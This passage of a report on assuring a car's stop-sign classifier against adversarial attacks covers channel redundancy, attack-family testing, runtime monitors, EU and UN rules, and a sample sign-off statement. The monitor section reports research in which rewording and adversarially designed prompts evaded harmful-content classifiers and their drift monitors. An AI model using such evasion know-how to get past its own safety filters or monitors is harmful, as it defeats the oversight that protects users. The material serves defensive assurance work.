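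Suppose one attack in ten is of a hard kind. Each channel misses 82% of the hard attacks and 2% of the rest, so it still misses 10% overall. The table compares this case with channels that have no weak spot, and with channels that are each weak against a different kind of attack, each kind making up a tenth of the total.

| Weak spots | Each channel misses | Both miss an average attack | Both miss the attacker's best choice |
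| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Same kind of attack | 10% | 6.8% | 67% |
| Different kinds | 10% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Channels with different weaknesses do better than independent ones against the average attack. But if two channels share a weakness, they are nearly useless against an attacker who has found it, even though neither influences the other.

Some attacks on stop-sign recognition can reach both channels. A sticker reaches every camera that can see the sign. Two cameras of the same model probably respond to the same sound frequencies. A second classifier that reads the same image receives the same altered pixels, and Leong found that a second text classifier misses some of the attacks that fool the first. A map is a better second channel because nothing on the sign can change it, but the car needs GPS to use the map, and someone can jam or fake GPS signals. Pairing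 a camera with a laser sensor doesn't remove the problem either, since Khan and colleagues simulated a combined attack on both.

Testers can measure the joint miss rate by running every attack against both channels at once and counting the attacks that both miss. If there are no joint misses in 300 independent attacks of one family, they can claim a joint miss rate of at most 1% for that family. The result doesn't extend to an unseen family, which might get past both channels even if no known family did. The manufacturer should therefore also record any power supply, mounting, training data, software or supplier that each pair of channels shares.

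### From a suspicious recording to a new family

Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer needs a routine for finding new families. It could have six steps:

1. **Collect.** Cars save a recording when the detector raises an alarm, when the family classifier answers "unknown", or when the camera and the map disagree. They also save a small random sample, because an attack that gets past every check triggers nothing.
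2. **Contain.** Adelard separates controlling an error, which stops further harm, from correcting it. The manufacturer might tell cars to avoid the affected roads while engineers are still looking for the cause.
3. **Reproduce.** Engineers recreate the attack on a test track, along with harmless counterparts, and decide whether it belongs to a known family.
4. **Test before retraining.** They run the current detector on the new family and record the result.
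5. **Add and retrain.** They put the family into a new version of the library, keeping the test examples away from the people who train the detector.
6. **Retest everything.** They repeat the tests on all the old families as well as the new one.

The manufacturer would probably be tempted to skip the test before retraining, but that test is its only chance to see how the released detector handles a truly unseen attack family.

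A sign-off should require retesting the old families even when only one family has changed. With ordinary software, engineers can often show that a small change leaves other parts alone. Adelard warns that changing a model's training data can alter its behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the change, and that developers should expect new errors as well as fixes. With six families, the manufacturer needs 1,800 library attacks, 300 per family, and 30 training runs for the held-out-family tests, five per family. A simple release rule could pass a family only if the detector misses no more than eight of its 300 attacks, which would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below the 5% limit.

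Collecting recordings from the road also gives attackers a way into the training data. Someone could stage odd signs in front of passing cars and hope the manufacturer trains on them with the wrong labels. People should therefore check where each recording came from before anyone uses it, and the cars shouldn't learn by themselves while driving. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to assure a system that keeps learning in use.

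Few organisations seem to have a routine like this working from end to end. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how developers monitor and govern machine-learning systems in use. Many proposed tools for monitoring, record-keeping or approval, but few connected warnings from a running system to the people accountable for it and to the evidence of compliance. Even fewer tested their tools in realistic use.

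### Updating the safety argument on the road

An assurance case normally changes only when someone revises it. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes a way to update the confidence in a claim while the system runs. Its example is a model that detects traffic cones at roadworks.

They split the confidence in each claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour of the claim and *s* against it,

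belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

In design tests, the model found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. This gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and almost no uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann then added some uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the test data.

During operation, a monitor checks ten frames at a time. A frame counts against the claim if the model misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Adding these counts to the test results would have little effect on its own. Even if all ten frames counted against the claim, belief would fall only from 0.956 to 0.952, because 2,440 earlier results outweigh them. Herd and Heinemann therefore also apply a penalty that moves belief to disbelief in proportion to how badly the ten frames went. In their simulations, confidence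 fell at once after a violation and recovered slowly.

This seems the right way round for safety, but the simulator gave the monitor the position of every cone. A real car can't detect which signs it has missed. The manufacturer could use the map as a substitute, although a mismatch might only mean that someone has removed a sign.

A larger problem with using the method for attacks is that confidence rises whenever the monitor detects no violation. If an unseen attack fools both the camera and the monitor, the car records a success, which raises confidence further. The manufacturer could reasonably use the method for claims about ordinary driving, but driving without detected violations shouldn't raise its confidence in a claim about attacks.

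### Noticing that the inputs have changed

Leong used a monitor to look for changes in a classifier's inputs without knowing which of the classifier's answers were right. The monitor compares the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with that of a fixed sample from before the change. It raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions passes a threshold, which Leong set using 50 streams of unchanged inputs.

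The experiment covered four classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content and five kinds of change, such as rewording or a mixture of languages. Each combination was run with two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for 800 runs in total. In each run, 500 harmless prompts came before 300 changed ones. Every run produced an alarm, but Leong counted only 694 (86.8%) as valid detections. In the others, the alarm came before the change, or a matching stream without the change also set off an alarm. With the smaller window, a valid alarm took about 40 prompts on average.

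Most of the changed prompts were harmful and the earlier ones weren't, so the test shows that the monitor can notice a different mix of inputs. It doesn't show that the monitor can notice falling accuracy. Three other results matter for a car:

- On harmless traffic from five different sources, the false alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.
- In a simulation, the monitor needed about 20% of inputs to be changed ones before it reliably noticed. A method that adds up small deviations over time managed with 4%, after about 930 inputs.
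- When attackers had designed the inputs to fool a particular classifier, that classifier's own monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because the attacked inputs scored like safe ones.

If one approach to a junction in a million is under attack, a monitor that pools data from the whole fleet will miss the attack. But an attack on one sign may affect every car that passes while it lasts, so the manufacturer would do better to compare results junction by junction, using the map as well as the classifier's own scores.

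An alarm should go to a person. Leong also tried to correct the classifiers' stated uncertainty automatically after an alarm, but the correction silently stopped working for three of the four classifiers. For one classifier, rewording the prompts reduced how often its answers included the right label from 89% to 17.5%, and the correction raised this only to 19%.

### What the rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must, where appropriate, take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article also says that backup or fail-safe plans can contribute to robustness. It does not explicitly require developers to address unknown attacks. Its requirement that systems be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities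 is broad enough to include such attacks, but measures need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2024) identified shortcomings in these provisions and was intended to inform the standards that would fill in the detail.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18282* is meant to give objective criteria for deciding whether a measure deals adequately with a vulnerability, including adversarial examples. It went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is listed for January 2027.

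This summer, the amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the trade association Leaseurope, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The National Law Review lists AI in critical infrastructure among the stand-alone systems.

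Neither date brings the stop-sign classifier directly under Article 15. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few articles apply to products under Section B of the Act's first annex, and Article 15 isn't among them. As passed in 2024, Section B includes the EU's vehicle and aviation laws. Those sectors set requirements through their own rules, which can take the Act's requirements into account.

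The Act's definition of "substantial modification" is still a useful model. A change to a system counts only if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. A manufacturer that wants to update its library every few months should therefore describe those updates, and the retests that go with them, in the first approval.

For vehicles, the main security rule is UN Regulation No. 155, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. As adopted in 2020, it requires a manufacturer to assess the risks to each vehicle type, protect against them, and monitor for attacks. The manufacturer must also keep checking whether its protections still work as new threats are discovered, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The certificate for its security management system lasts at most three years. The regulation comes closest to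 a duty to deal with unknown attacks, but it requires a response once somebody has found one. It doesn't set a detection rate for unseen attack families or require tests on held-out families.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is still developing its rules for AI. It has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes this as a first step, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to fit the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA notes that AI systems may be sensitive to cyber threats and model updates, and insists that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". This principle is sound, but it doesn't specify how an applicant should test for an uncatalogued attack.

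| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Attacks | Unknown attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028; no direct effect on cars or aircraft | Names adversarial examples | No explicit duty |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | In force | Risk assessment, protection, monitoring and response | Duty to reassess as new threats appear |
| EASA's AI specifications | Proposed | Cyber threats are a stated concern | No settled requirement |

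A manufacturer could probably satisfy the current rules without running a held-out-family test. If the person who signs off the car wants this test, they will have to ask for it.

### A model sign-off statement

The statement below collects the conditions. **Every figure, version and date in it is invented.** It assumes the manufacturer has fixed the detector's weakness against acoustic attacks, so the detector now misses at most three of 300 attacks from any family.

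| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Approved system | Sign classifier 4.2 and attack detector 2.1, on the production camera |
| Attack library | Version 3.0, completed 1 September 2026; five families, 300 attacks each |
| Worst known family | 1% missed (3 of 300); 95% upper bound 2.6% |
| Held-out families | Detection from 85% (stickers) down to 30% (acoustic); 35% for stickers when projected light is also left out |
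| Adaptive attacks | Testers who knew the detector got 55 of 100 redesigned stickers past it |
| False alarms | 11 in 200 hours of ordinary driving; 95% upper bound 0.09 an hour |
| Tolerated unseen share | 2.5% of attacks, for an overall miss limit of 5% |
| Excluded channels | Near-infrared light; combined camera and laser attacks; tampering with the map or GPS |
| Permitted roads | Roads where someone has checked the stop signs against the map in the past 30 days; no roadworks |
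| Fallback | Slow down, obey the map and treat the next junction as a stop; without GPS, give way at every junction and park |
| Expiry | 30 September 2027 |
| Accountable person | Head of vehicle safety, by name |

The approval reopens if any of these happens:

- someone publishes or uses an attack from outside the library that works on the production camera
- the manufacturer changes the camera, the classifier, the detector or their training data
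- the detector misses more than eight of 300 attacks from any family in a retest
- three cars in one day fail to see the same mapped stop sign
- confirmed attacks suggest that the unseen share is above 2.5%.

The tolerated share is low because it is calculated from the upper bound for known attacks and assumes that the detector misses every unseen one. It is also nearly impossible to verify. Even if the manufacturer could sample attacks at random, it would need about 120 confirmed attacks, all from known families, to show that the share is below 2.5%. The entry for adaptive attacks is a reminder that the 5% limit can hold only against people who copy old methods. The expiry date is a judgement, based loosely on the publication of about one new method or variant a year.

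### Refusing or approving with conditions

The first argument for refusing sign-off is the manufacturer's own results. The detector misses 70% of acoustic attacks when it hasn't trained on them, and more than half of the stickers redesigned by informed testers. Infrared is one of the excluded channels, and researchers have already published an attack that uses it. An attacker needs only one method that works, and can then use it on every car with the same software. Conditions attached to a sign-off may not help much if nobody enforces them, and a manufacturer with a million cars on the road will press hard for renewal. Other road users bear part of the risk without having agreed to it.

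The case for conditional approval is that no test can show that a classifier resists every unseen attack, so an authority that demanded such proof would have to refuse every sign classifier, however safe the rest of the car. The car is safer than a human driver in one respect, because its map makes it stop even where someone has stolen the stop sign. If the car prevents more crashes than attackers cause, refusing it also leads to deaths. Some evidence that a reviewer would like, such as how often attacks happen, can also be gathered only once the car is in use.

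The decision should depend on what happens when the detector misses an attack. On the permitted roads, the map makes the car stop even if an attack fools both the camera and the detector, so approval there seems reasonable, provided that whole-vehicle tests confirm the response. At roadworks with an unmapped stop sign, the car depends on its camera and on a detector that may miss most new attacks. A reviewer should refuse approval for those roads until the car has another way to determine that it must stop.
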